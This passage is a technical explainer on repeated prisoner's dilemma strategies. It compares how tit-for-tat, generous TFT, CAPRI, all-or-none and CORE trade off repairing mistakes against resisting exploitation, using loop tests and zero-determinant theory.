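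| CAPRI | 2e | 13e | 2.85 |

Ranked only by how quickly they repair mistakes, CAPRI and ES1 would tie for first. When losses from traps are included, CAPRI comes last. Win-stay, lose-shift comes first because it has no traps, even though it loses more than twice as much per repair as CAPRI. These payoffs are only for play against a copy of the same strategy. Against a defector, win-stay, lose-shift does far worse than the other three. ES1's largest trap loss comes from mutual defection, even though it takes three slips to get there, because leaving takes two. The share of rounds spent there is again proportional to e.

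A pattern whose slip total is one higher than that of cooperation keeps a share of order e, so a trap is negligible next to ordinary repairs only if its total is at least two higher. Counting slips can therefore show that a strategy is efficient but not how efficient, because the size of the loss depends on the number of ways the slips can happen.

When Murase and Baek extended CAPRI to larger groups, full cooperation became less frequent. At a slip rate of e = 10<sup>−4</sup>, all players cooperated in 99.9% of rounds with two players, 99.7% with three and 97.8% with four. For n players, the chance per round of leaving full defection is n·e<sup>n−1</sup>, and the chance of leaving full cooperation is of order e<sup>n</sup>. The second divided by the first is always of order e, but its coefficient probably grows with n. Murase and Baek suggest that this could limit how large a group can sustain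 cooperation at a given slip rate, and that the rules might need revising for large groups.

The results also depend on the length of the game. At e = 0.01, two ES1 players who start by cooperating fall into mutual defection about once in 87,000 rounds and stay there for about 1,400. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a cooperating pair will rarely fall into mutual defection, but a pair that opened with defection would have only about an even chance of getting out. CAPRI players enter their trap more often, about once in 770 rounds, but leave it after 50. In a 50-round game that begins with cooperation, the trap lowers each player's score by about 0.04 points per round, compared with 0.13 in a long game, and the players average about 2.94.

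## Testing whether an opponent can exploit the strategy

Defensibility, unlike efficiency, must hold against every possible co-player, and there are too many to test individually. If A's strategy is fixed, a graph can show everything B could do. B can exploit A repeatedly only if this graph contains a certain kind of loop.

### The loop test

Yi and colleagues stated the condition in terms of payoffs along loops, and Murase and Baek reduced it to a count of defections.

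1. Draw a node for every state.
2. At each state, look up A's next move. Draw two arrows from the state, one for B cooperating in the next round and one for B defecting.
3. Score each state by its latest round: +1 if A alone defected, −1 if B alone defected, and 0 if both made the same move. Each point stands for a payoff difference of T − S = 5.
4. Look for a loop with a negative total. If there is none, the strategy is defensible.

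For a memory of one round the graph has only four states. Here it is for two strategies, with A's move first.

| State | Score | TFT leads to | Win-stay, lose-shift leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (c, c) | 0 | (c, c) or (c, d) | (c, c) or (c, d) |
| (c, d) | −1 | (d, c) or (d, d) | (d, c) or (d, d) |
| (d, c) | +1 | (c, c) or (c, d) | (d, c) or (d, d) |
| (d, d) | 0 | (d, c) or (d, d) | (c, c) or (c, d) |

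TFT's graph has six loops that pass through no state twice, and each totals zero. One of them runs from (c, d) to (d, d) to (d, c) and back, scoring −1, 0 and +1. Win-stay, lose-shift fails because its graph has a loop from (c, d) to (d, d) and back, which totals −1. B follows that loop by defecting in every round.

Murase and Baek show that when A remembers only one round, two of its moves determine whether B can exploit it. A must defect after (c, d), or B could defect forever while A cooperates. A must also defect after (d, d), or play could alternate between (d, d) and (c, d), as it does for win-stay, lose-shift. These two moves are sufficient because, once exploited, A defects until it has exploited B once in return. The moves after (c, c) and (d, c) are free, so four of the 16 strategies pass: TFT, grim trigger, AllD, and one that cooperates only after exploiting its co-player.

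### Why it is enough to check loops

As long as A does not slip, play is a walk along the arrows. Whenever the walk returns to a state it has already visited, we can remove the loop in between. If the strategy passes the test, none of these loops has a negative total. The remaining walk visits no state twice, so it includes each state ending in (c, d) at most once. There are 4<sup>m−1</sup> such states, which is 1, 4 or 16 for a memory of one, two or three rounds. At 5 points each, B's lead can therefore grow by at most 5, 20 or 80 points after the first m rounds, however long the game lasts. These are rough upper limits, and a particular strategy may do much better. TFT's limit of 5 points, for instance, covers the whole game, including the opening round.

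B's strategy plays no part in this argument. A co-player with a longer memory has more elaborate reasons for choosing an arrow, but the arrows are the same. One who moves at random takes a random walk through the graph, and since the limit holds for every walk, it holds for the average. Someone who knows A's strategy in full can pick the best walk available, and even that one gains no more than the limit. (Yi and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a longer route, matching each candidate against all 65,536 deterministic two-round opponents from every starting state.)

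An accidental move by B still follows one of the arrows. An accidental move by A does not, so it starts a new walk in which B can gain another limited lead. Since A slips in a fraction e of the rounds, B's advantage per round is at most a constant times e, which approaches zero as slips become rare.

A strategy with a losing loop could still be defensible if B could enter the loop only after two slips by A in quick succession and A's next slip ended it. The share of rounds spent in the loop would then be proportional to e. Murase and Baek therefore call the test a sufficient condition.

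### Searching for a losing loop

Listing the loops one by one is hopeless in a graph of 64 states. Murase and Baek use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points on a map, with scores in place of distances. It keeps a table of the lowest total for getting from each state i to each state j, at first counting only direct arrows. It then allows routes that pass through one particular state k, and replaces an entry whenever the detour is lower:

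δ<sub>ij</sub> ← min(δ<sub>ij</sub>, δ<sub>ik</sub> + δ<sub>kj</sub>).

After every state has served as k, each diagonal entry in the table is the lowest total for leaving a state and returning to it. A negative entry means that a losing loop exists. For win-stay, lose-shift, the diagonal entry for (c, d) drops to −1 as soon as routes may pass through (d, d). The number of steps is the cube of the number of states, so a strategy with a memory of three rounds takes 262,144 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

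There are 2×10<sup>19</sup> three-round strategies, too many to repeat this for each one, so Murase and Baek ran the algorithm on partly specified strategies. They started with no moves fixed and no arrows, and added two arrows each time they fixed a move. If a negative number appeared on the diagonal, they could discard every strategy that shared the moves fixed so far. They fixed the moves after (c, d) first, since every losing loop passes through a state whose last round was (c, d).

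AllD is a useful first opponent to test, and Yi and colleagues checked play against it after narrowing the candidates with their other two requirements and before going through all the loops. A player can never win back a point lost to AllD, so a defensible strategy must settle into permanent defection against it from any starting state. With two rounds of memory, this fixes A's move in three of the four states in which B has just defected twice. A must defect at (cc, dd) and (dd, dd), where cooperating would lead to repeated losses, and at (cd, dd), the only state from which A can enter (dd, dd). That requirement alone cuts the 65,536 strategies to 8,192, about a quarter of which (2,144) are defensible.

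### Being outscored and inviting exploitation

Tit-for-two-tats forgives accidents by defecting only if the co-player defected in both of the last two rounds. It is efficient, but it fails the loop test against an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating. This opponent never defects twice in a row, so A always cooperates. The table compares this case with several others, and each pattern repeats forever.

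| A's strategy | B's play | A's moves | B's moves | Loop total | A's average | B's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Alternates | cc | dc | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Two defections, then one cooperation | ccd | ddc | −1 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Win-stay, lose-shift | ccdd | dddc | −1 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | AllD | cd | dd | −1 | 0.5 | 3 |
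| TFT | Alternates | cd | dc | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | Alternates | dd | dc | +1 | 3 | 0.5 |

All four failures have the same loop total, but they differ in whether B gains by continuing. B could get 3 per round by cooperating with either of the strategies that fail. Alternating against tit-for-two-tats raises this to 4, while AllD against win-stay, lose-shift still gets exactly 3, so B gains only by exploiting tit-for-two-tats. Win-stay, lose-shift nevertheless does worse when exploited, getting 0.5 per round compared with 1.5 for tit-for-two-tats. Which weakness matters more depends on the opponents. Players who look for their best reply will find the alternating pattern and use it, whereas habitual defectors do the most damage to win-stay, lose-shift.

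The same graph shows whether B can do better than steady cooperation if each round is scored as B's payoff minus 3, which gives 0 for (c, c), +2 for (c, d), −3 for (d, c) and −2 for (d, d). B can do better if any loop has a positive total. The alternator's loop against tit-for-two-tats totals +2, while AllD's loop against win-stay, lose-shift totals 2 − 2 = 0. A defensible strategy always passes this test, because B cannot average more than 3 per round without getting more than A. Win-stay, lose-shift and generous TFT, which forgives some defections at random, both score less than AllD when playing against it, but neither makes defection more profitable than steady cooperation, provided generous TFT does not forgive too often.

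Players do find such patterns. Craig Feathers entered a program called Tranquilizer in the second tournament. As Axelrod described it, the program cooperated for the first dozen or two moves, defected once, and then defected more often if the other player kept cooperating. It never defected twice in a row as long as it averaged at least 2.25 points a move, so tit-for-two-tats would not have retaliated against any of those defections. Win-stay, lose-shift produces the third pattern in the table simply by following its own rule, and gets 2.75, less than the 3 it would earn from cooperation.

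### Strategies that fix a relation between the payoffs

The loop test assumes that A's strategy is deterministic. Suppose instead that after (c, d) A cooperates again with probability one half. The graph then contains a losing loop from (c, d) to itself, but B can stay in it only while A happens to keep cooperating, and A may recover the loss elsewhere. For strategies that move at random, we should look at average outcomes, which we can often work out using the theory of zero-determinant strategies. William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced these strategies in 2012. They let one player enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does.

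*Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) derives the relation from Akin's lemma. The probability that A will cooperate in the next round, minus 1 if A cooperated in this round, is the expected change in A's cooperation between the two rounds. Over a whole game, these changes add up to the difference between A's last round and its first, which is at most 1 in size. Their long-run average is therefore zero, no matter how B plays.

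Suppose A chooses its four probabilities so that this change equals αs<sub>A</sub> + βs<sub>B</sub> + γ after every outcome, where s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the two payoffs in that round and α, β and γ are constants. The average of this expression must be zero, so απ<sub>A</sub> + βπ<sub>B</sub> + γ = 0. For TFT the change is 0 after (c, c), −1 after (c, d), +1 after (d, c) and 0 after (d, d). These are the scores of the loop test, and they equal (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)/5, so TFT enforces π<sub>A</sub> = π<sub>B</sub>.

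Other choices of the constants give other kinds of control. If A cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after (c, c), (c, d), (d, c) and (d, d), it holds B's average payoff at 2. With 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, A enforces π<sub>A</sub> − 1 = 3(π<sub>B</sub> − 1), which is extortion. Two players always earn at least 2 between them in a round, so under this relation π<sub>B</sub> is at least 1 and π<sub>A</sub> is at least π<sub>B</sub>, which makes the extortionate strategy defensible. The loop test would still reject it for the reason above, because it cooperates half the time after B has exploited it.

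Generous zero-determinant strategies aim at mutual cooperation and accept the larger share of any shortfall. They enforce 3 − π<sub>B</sub> = χ(3 − π<sub>A</sub>), where χ is above 0 and at most 1. The probabilities of cooperating are

- 1 after (c, c),
- 1 − φ(2 + 3χ) after (c, d),
- φ(3 + 2χ) after (d, c),
- 2φ(1 − χ) after (d, d),

where φ is a constant that A can choose within limits. Yi and colleagues show that TFT is the only deterministic member of this family. They use a game in which cooperating costs one player a fixed amount and gives the other a larger one, but the argument works for the payoffs here too. In a deterministic strategy all four numbers must be 0 or 1. If the last were 1, φ would be more than 1/2 and the third number more than 3/2, which is not a probability. So the last is 0, and either φ = 0 or χ = 1. Setting φ = 0 gives a player who repeats its own last move forever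 and enforces nothing. With χ = 1, the middle two numbers are 1 − 5φ and 5φ, and φ = 1/5 turns them into 0 and 1. The result is TFT.

Yi and colleagues conclude from this that a defensible strategy should normally play TFT. This is too strong, because defensibility requires only that A not fall behind, which is an inequality, and grim trigger satisfies it without fixing any relation between the payoffs. Murase and Baek later found many three-round friendly rivals that are not variants of TFT. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) study how to enforce inequalities directly in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*. They suppose that players bear an internal cost when their actions conflict with their values, and prove that no zero-determinant strategy then exists, but that a player can still keep a combination of the two payoffs above or below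 zero.

Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proves a version of the relation between averages for games of any length, in which the expected running total of the quantity a strategy controls stays within a fixed bound. For TFT, the bound on the payoff difference is again 5 points. For the strategy that holds B at 2 per round, B's expected total after n rounds stays within 3 points of 2n. The bounds are useful when long-run averages do not exist. Against TFT, for example, B could cooperate in rounds 10 to 27, defect in rounds 28 to 81, cooperate in rounds 82 to 243, and keep alternating, with each block three times as long as the last. Both players' averages would swing between about 1.5 and 2.5 forever, but B would never lead by more than 5 points.

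### Why imitators are hard to beat

Economists reached the same property through an experiment. Peter Duersch and others had people play a market game for two firms against computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except one, which copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round. In *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010), Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper then asked how badly such an imitator could lose to the worst possible opponent, one who knows its rule and opening move, has unlimited patience, never errs, and wants only to get as far ahead as possible.

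In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit the imitator without limit, winning every round by playing paper against rock, scissors when the imitator copies paper, and rock when it copies scissors. Duersch and colleagues call this a money pump and prove that one exists only if the game contains such a cycle, in which every move loses to some other. A game with two moves cannot contain one, because two moves cannot each beat the other. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, points out that in the prisoner's dilemma this imitator is grim trigger. It copies its co-player only after being outscored, which happens only after (c, d), and from then on it defects.

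The later theorem of Duersch and colleagues covers a wider class of imitators. An imitator in this class must copy the co-player's last move after a round in which it was outscored, and otherwise may either copy that move or repeat its own. The class includes TFT, grim trigger, AllD and two-tits-for-tat, which answers each defection with two. It excludes tit-for-two-tats and win-stay, lose-shift. In the prisoner's dilemma, every member defects after (c, d) and after (d, d), as a one-round strategy must do to pass the loop test.

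The protection depends on the opponent losing as much from retaliation as it gained by defecting. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) finds that when the payoffs alternate between two sets, TFT equalises the players' payoffs only if those sets meet an extra condition. For example, if T − S were 5 in odd rounds and 3 in even rounds, B could defect in every odd round, accept the retaliation in the even ones, and gain 2 points on A every two rounds. Retaliation must also fall on the player who defected. Ueda's 2025 paper considers a player who copies a colleague in a parallel game instead of its own opponent. Copying is then safe only if each player's payoff depends only on their own move, which is not true of the prisoner's dilemma.

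"Unbeatable" in this literature means not losing, and the usual result is a tie. TFT can do no better than tie over the long run because the payoff difference over each of its loops is zero, and a tie with AllD yields only 1 point a round. Strategies that outscore the opponent in some loops can finish ahead. When Murase and Baek drew co-players at random from probabilistic strategies with three-round memory, their strategy CAPRI scored strictly more than most of them, while TFT-ATFT mostly tied.

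Two imitators that always defect after (c, d) and after (d, d) cannot repair a slip. Suppose A defects by accident during mutual cooperation. B must defect in the next round. If A defects too, both keep defecting. If A cooperates, B has exploited A, so A must defect in the following round. If B then cooperates, the players are back in the position they were in just after the slip, and if B defects, they are in mutual defection. They never cooperate in the same round again without another slip. Every one-round strategy that passes the loop test defects in both cases, so none of them is efficient. To repair a slip, a strategy must sometimes cooperate after (c, d) or (d, d), and it needs at least two rounds of memory to do so only in states that an opponent cannot use to exploit it repeatedly.

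## The price of forgiveness in generous strategies

A one-round strategy that always defects after its co-player defects cannot restore mutual cooperation with itself after a slip. This includes every deterministic one-round strategy whose average payoff never falls below a co-player's. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, list all 16 deterministic one-round strategies in the limit of rare slips. Three cooperate fully with themselves: AllC, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that defects only after mutual defection. None of these is among the four that never earn less than a co-player on average.

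Randomness looks like a way out, since a player who lets an occasional defection pass can end a feud without letting every defection pass.

### Why random moves do not help

Suppose A cooperates with probability p<sub>1</sub> after (c, c), p<sub>2</sub> after (c, d), p<sub>3</sub> after (d, c) and p<sub>4</sub> after (d, d). Let v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>4</sub> be the long-run shares of rounds with these four outcomes. If p<sub>1</sub> is below 1, the strategy is not efficient, because two players using it leave mutual cooperation at a fixed rate however rare slips become. If p<sub>4</sub> is above 0, A cooperates with an AllD player in at least p<sub>4</sub>/(1 + p<sub>4</sub>) of all rounds and falls 5 points behind in each. A strategy that is efficient and does not keep falling behind AllD must therefore have p<sub>1</sub> = 1 and p<sub>4</sub> = 0. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012)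 calls these properties "agreeable" and "firm".

Akin's identity, used earlier for zero-determinant strategies, limits the other two. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, write it as a balance between A's switches out of cooperation and back into it:

(1−p<sub>1</sub>)v<sub>1</sub> + (1−p<sub>2</sub>)v<sub>2</sub> = p<sub>3</sub>v<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>4</sub>v<sub>4</sub>.

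With p<sub>1</sub> = 1 and p<sub>4</sub> = 0 this becomes (1−p<sub>2</sub>)v<sub>2</sub> = p<sub>3</sub>v<sub>3</sub>. B's lead per round is 5(v<sub>2</sub> − v<sub>3</sub>). If p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> is more than 1, then 1−p<sub>2</sub> is smaller than p<sub>3</sub>, so v<sub>3</sub> is smaller than v<sub>2</sub> and B is ahead as long as (c, d) keeps occurring. B can ensure this by tossing a coin every round. For example, if A always cooperates after (d, c) and forgives half the time after (c, d), a coin-tossing B exploits A in a third of all rounds, A exploits B in a sixth, and B leads by 0.83 per round. A defensible strategy therefore needs p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> ≤ 1.

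When two users of such a strategy play each other, a round in which only one of them defected leads to mutual cooperation with probability p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> and to mutual defection with probability (1−p<sub>2</sub>)(1−p<sub>3</sub>). The second probability minus the first is 1 − p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>3</sub>, which is never negative. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection each last until a player makes an error, which happens at the same rate in both. Play therefore enters mutual defection at least as often as mutual cooperation and leaves it no faster.

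Including slips changes each probability p to p + e − 2ep, which keeps the sum at or below 1, so the result holds at every slip rate. If x, y and z are the shares of mutual cooperation, mutual defection and one-sided defection, and p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> include slips, the exact relation is

y − x = z(1 − p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>3</sub>)/(2e).

Mutual cooperation takes up at most half the rounds. If x, y and z are the shares of rounds with mutual cooperation, mutual defection and one-sided defection, the average payoff is 3x + y + 2.5z, which equals 2 + (x − y) + z/2. One-sided rounds also take up at most half the time, because a slip turns a matching round into a one-sided one with probability 2e(1−e), and a one-sided round is followed by a matching one at least as often. The payoff is therefore at most 2.25, which TFT already earns. Adding randomness to a strategy that remembers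 only one round cannot improve on TFT unless the player accepts scoring less than some opponent.

### Forgiving one defection in ten, or one in three

Generous TFT accepts this. It cooperates after the co-player cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates anyway with probability q. To find how well two users do together, follow one move as it passes back and forth, as with TFT. A cooperative move produces another with probability 1−e. A defection produces cooperation with probability q(1−e) + (1−q)e = q + e − 2eq. The long-run share of cooperative moves is therefore

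(q + e − 2eq)/(q + 2e − 2eq).

Suppose two generous tit-for-tat (TFT) players each forgive a defection with probability q and slip with probability e. At q = 0, their long-run cooperation rate is one half. For any fixed q above 0, the rate approaches 1 as slips become rare, so generous TFT is efficient in that limit. When e is much smaller than q, the rate falls short of 1 by about e/q.

Against AllD, generous TFT cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds, and in each of these the defector gets 5 while the forgiving player gets 0. With the probabilities 1, q, 1 and q, Akin's identity gives v<sub>2</sub> − v<sub>3</sub> = q(v<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>4</sub>), so any co-player's lead is 5q times the share of rounds in which that co-player defects. AllD is therefore the worst case, because it always defects. The table uses e = 0.01 for play between two generous TFT players and assumes no errors in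 the AllD columns.

| q | Cooperation with itself | Payoff with itself | Payoff against AllD | AllD's payoff | AllD's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (TFT) | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 2.83 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 95.4% | 2.95 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 97.1% | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from the first few per cent. Raising the forgiveness probability q from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.58 to the payoff that two users of the strategy earn against each other. Raising it from 0.2 to 1/3 adds only 0.02 and widens AllD's lead by 0.67 per round.

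The impossibility proof holds the strategy fixed while slips become rarer. A player who knows the slip rate e can avoid this limit by setting q to the square root of e, because the shortfall in cooperation and AllD's lead then both approach zero as e does. At e = 0.01 this gives q = 0.1, as in the table. At e = 0.0001 it gives q = 0.01, with 99.0 per cent cooperation and a lead of 0.05. Both losses shrink only with the square root of e, whereas those of a friendly rival shrink in proportion to e. The player also has to know e, and underestimating it leads to long feuds.

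### Molander's limit

In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) showed that some unconditional generosity repairs TFT without exposing its user to exploitation. Exploitation here must mean, more narrowly, that a co-player does better by defecting than by cooperating, since generous TFT still earns less than AllD when the two play each other.

A looks only at B's last move, so B's expected future payoff depends only on that move too. B therefore has three basic repeating patterns to choose from, and these determine the limit on q.

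- If B always cooperates, B averages 3.
- If B always defects, B averages 5q + (1−q) = 1 + 4q. This is at most 3 if q ≤ 1/2.
- If B alternates, B gets 5 when defecting, because A has just seen cooperation, and 3q on average when cooperating. The average is (5 + 3q)/2, which is at most 3 if q ≤ 1/3.

Alternation is the more tempting of the two ways to defect, so the limit is 1/3. For general payoffs, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak give the limit as the smaller of 1 − (T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P). They require q to be strictly below this limit, since at 1/3 an alternating co-player also averages 3, while A averages 2.17.

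The limit on how often a generous strategy can safely forgive depends on the payoffs. Raising the temptation payoff T from 5 to 5.5 halves the limit to 1/6, so a player who misjudges the other player's temptation payoff may forgive too often. Friendly rival strategies don't carry this risk.

Staying below the limit also lets AllC invade generous TFT. At q = 0.1 and e = 0.01, a lone AllC player among generous TFT players earns 2.96, while they earn 2.91 with each other. At q = 1/3, both earn about 2.97. A player who retaliates against a slip gains 2 points at once but loses an average of 3(1−q) in the next round, so below the limit a player who never retaliates does better. Generous TFT also fails the distinguishability test, because its lead over AllC, about 5e(1−q), goes to zero as e does.

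### Retaliating for a fixed number of rounds

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, start from three requirements instead of efficiency and defensibility.

- Mutual cooperation: the strategy continues to cooperate after both players have cooperated.
- Error correction: from any history, two users return to mutual cooperation within k+1 rounds.
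- Retaliation: after being exploited, the user defects for at least the next k rounds.

"Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity" (Hilbe et al., 2017) proves that any strategy that is mutually cooperative, error-correcting and retaliating is equivalent to the all-or-none strategy of order k. This strategy cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds, whether both cooperated or both defected. The order 1 strategy is win-stay, lose-shift.

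All-or-none strategies are subgame perfect if k ≥ (T−R)/(R−P). A player who defects during mutual cooperation gains T−R = 2 once and then loses R−P = 2 in each of k rounds of mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, k = 1 is just enough. With T = 5.5, k must be at least 2.

AllD always defects, so the moves match whenever the all-or-none player defects. After k such rounds the player cooperates, AllD exploits it, and the count starts again. AllD therefore exploits the player once every k+1 rounds, averaging 1 + 4/(k+1) per round and leading by 5/(k+1). The cooperation rates below use the formula ε + (1−2ε)[(1−ε)² + ε²]<sup>k</sup> from Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, with ε = e = 0.01.

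| k | Cooperation with itself | Payoff with itself | AllD's free rounds | Payoff against AllD | AllD's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.1% | 2.95 | 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 95.2% | 2.91 | 1 in 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 2.88 | 1 in 4 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 89.7% | 2.80 | 1 in 6 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 81.2% | 2.63 | 1 in 11 | 0.91 | 1.36 |

Generous TFT with q = 1/(k+1) cooperates with AllD as often as the all-or-none strategy does, but earns more against itself. For k = 5 it earns 2.94 instead of 2.80, because it loses about (k+1)e per round to slips, while the all-or-none strategy loses (4k+1)e. The all-or-none strategy is, however, protected against AllC. If it defects by accident against AllC, the moves no longer match, so it keeps defecting. For k = 2 it resumes cooperation only after slips in two consecutive rounds, at a rate of about 4e² per round, whereas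 a single slip ends cooperation at a rate of 2e. As slips become rare, it therefore exploits AllC in practically every round. Hilbe and colleagues note that a rule that forgives at random resists AllD equally well but can be replaced by AllC, which then lets defectors invade.

A search of every deterministic two-round strategy at e = 0.01, in a game where a cooperator loses 1 point and the co-player gains b points, found 11 cooperative strategies that, for some b between 1 and 10, do strictly better against themselves than any other deterministic two-round strategy does against them. Four are equivalent to the all-or-none strategy of order 2, four to win-stay, lose-shift, and three are versions of win-stay, lose-shift that react a round late. All 11 cooperate after two rounds of mutual defection, so they give AllD free rounds and none is defensible. This is strong evidence that forgiveness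 has a use beyond repairing slips. Two players stuck in mutual defection both gain if one of them cooperates on purpose. Every defensible rule must forbid this, so when both players use such a rule, either could do better by switching to another.

### Counting agreement instead of remembering it

Raising k deters defectors, but it makes users slow to recover and unable to cooperate with users of a different k. Zhang, Wu and Wang tried to reduce these drawbacks with a rule that lets one mismatch pass after t rounds of mutual cooperation. AllD cannot exploit this, because it never cooperates. But a co-player who counts rounds can cooperate t times, defect once and repeat, averaging 3 + 2/(t+1) per round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. Zhang, Wu and Wang report that the rule wins against classic strategies with a memory of one round, but those strategies cannot time a defection in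 this way.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, propose a sturdier variant called CORE, which needs no record of individual rounds. The player keeps a single number, the consistency index, which starts at 0 and can rise to a threshold θ*. The player updates the index after each round and cooperates only when it is at the threshold.

1. If the moves matched, add 1, up to the threshold.
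2. If they differed and the index was below the threshold, subtract 1, but not below 0.
3. If they differed and the index was at the threshold, reset it to 0.

With θ* = 1, CORE is again win-stay, lose-shift. Against AllD, the index rises by one each round of mutual defection until it reaches the threshold, when CORE cooperates once and the index returns to 0. AllD therefore exploits CORE once every θ*+1 rounds, as it does an all-or-none strategy with k = θ*. The equilibrium condition is also the same, θ* ≥ 1/(b−1) in the game where cooperation costs 1 and gives b, and θ* ≥ (T−R)/(R−P) for other payoffs.

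CORE differs from all-or-none in its second rule, under which a second slip during recovery sets the players back one step instead of returning them to the beginning. This gains little when the two players are identical. At e = 0.01 and a threshold of 5, CORE players cooperate in 89.9 per cent of rounds, against 89.7 per cent for all-or-none. The rule matters much more when the two players use different thresholds. Here both pairs are recovering from a slip just before round 1.

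| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-none, k=2 | d | d | c | d | d | c | d | d | c |
| All-or-none, k=3 | d | d | d | d | d | d | d | d | d |
| CORE, threshold 2 | d | d | c | d | d | c | c | c | c |
| CORE, threshold 3 | d | d | d | d | d | c | c | c | c |

The more patient all-or-none player never sees three matching rounds in a row, so the pair never recovers. The more patient CORE player loses one step in round 3 and regains it by round 5. This recovery fails if one player's threshold is 1, because the other player's index then rises and falls by one forever.

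CORE did well in simulations by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. At b = 1.2, where no one- or two-round strategy can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, cooperation rose sharply once they added CORE with a threshold of 8 or more, although the equilibrium condition requires only 5. CORE also outperformed 241 programs from a public library of strategies when the slip rate was 1 per cent and b was at least 1.4. At b = 1.5, a threshold of 3 meets the equilibrium condition, but AllD still took over from most starting mixtures of CORE and AllD. When 50 versions of CORE with thresholds from 1 to 50 competed, one with a moderate threshold did best, because low thresholds let other strategies invade and high ones make recovery too slow.

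### Reacting to the co-player's last few moves

A generous player can avoid repeatedly cooperating with AllD if it can tell a single defection from a run of them. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* works out how generous a strategy can be if it depends only on the co-player's last n moves. The main step is a proof that the co-player always has a deterministic best reply that depends only on its own last n moves. This leaves 16 replies to check for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3.

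In the game where cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player b, a strategy that only counts defections may cooperate with probability at most 1 − k/(nb) after k defections in the last n moves. AllD always defects, so the strategy may cooperate with it in up to 1 − 1/b of rounds, however long the memory. When b = 3, that is two rounds in three.

For T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the conditions come from the cycles that B's last two moves can follow. Here p<sub>cd</sub> is A's probability of cooperating when B cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round. The other subscripts work the same way, and p<sub>cc</sub> = 1. B can repeat five patterns that include defection, and each must give B an average payoff of at most 3 per round. The last column uses p<sub>cd</sub> = 1, p<sub>dc</sub> = 1/3 and p<sub>dd</sub> = 0.

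| B repeats | Condition on A's strategy | B's average in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d | p<sub>dd</sub> ≤ 1/2 | 1.00 |
| c, d | 3p<sub>cd</sub> + 4p<sub>dc</sub> ≤ 5 | 2.67 |
| c, c, d | p<sub>cd</sub> + p<sub>dc</sub> ≤ 4/3 | 3.00 |
| c, d, d | 4p<sub>cd</sub> + 4p<sub>dc</sub> + 3p<sub>dd</sub> ≤ 7 | 2.44 |
| c, c, d, d | 4p<sub>cd</sub> + 3p<sub>dc</sub> + 3p<sub>dd</sub> ≤ 6 | 2.75 |

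After a defection, the example strategy cooperates in the next round, then retaliates one round later with probability 2/3 if B has gone back to cooperating. After two defections in a row, it always defects. No co-player can average more than 3 against it, and AllD gets no free rounds apart from slips. The strategy is also efficient, because two cooperating users fall into lasting mutual defection only after four slips close together, and one slip is enough to get them out.

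It still isn't defensible, because a co-player who defects in every third round averages 3 and leaves A with 2.44. Giving AllD nothing also has a small drawback. With p<sub>dd</sub> = 0, two users who open with mutual defection keep defecting until one of them slips, which takes about 50 rounds on average at e = 0.01. A small positive p<sub>dd</sub> would let them leave sooner, but it would also give AllD a few free rounds. In a search of deterministic strategies with up to three rounds of memory, Murase and Baek found friendly rivals only among those that remember at least four moves in total, their own and the co-player's combined. A player who watches only the co-player's last two or three moves remembers too few.

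### What the loss buys

One argument for accepting free rounds is that they take few points from the forgiving player. When generous TFT forgives an AllD player, its own score for that round drops by 1 point, from P to S, while the defector's rises by 4, so the gap between them grows by 5. At q = 1/3, AllD leads by an average of 1.67 points per round, but forgiveness lowers its opponent's score by only 0.33. The defector averages 2.33, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

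That loss is smaller than the gain from forgiveness when users of the same strategy play each other. At e = 0.01, generous TFT with q = 1/3 averages 2.97 per round against itself and 0.69 against AllD, while TFT averages 2.25 and 1.02. In long games, generous TFT therefore scores more than TFT unless over two thirds of its games are against AllD.

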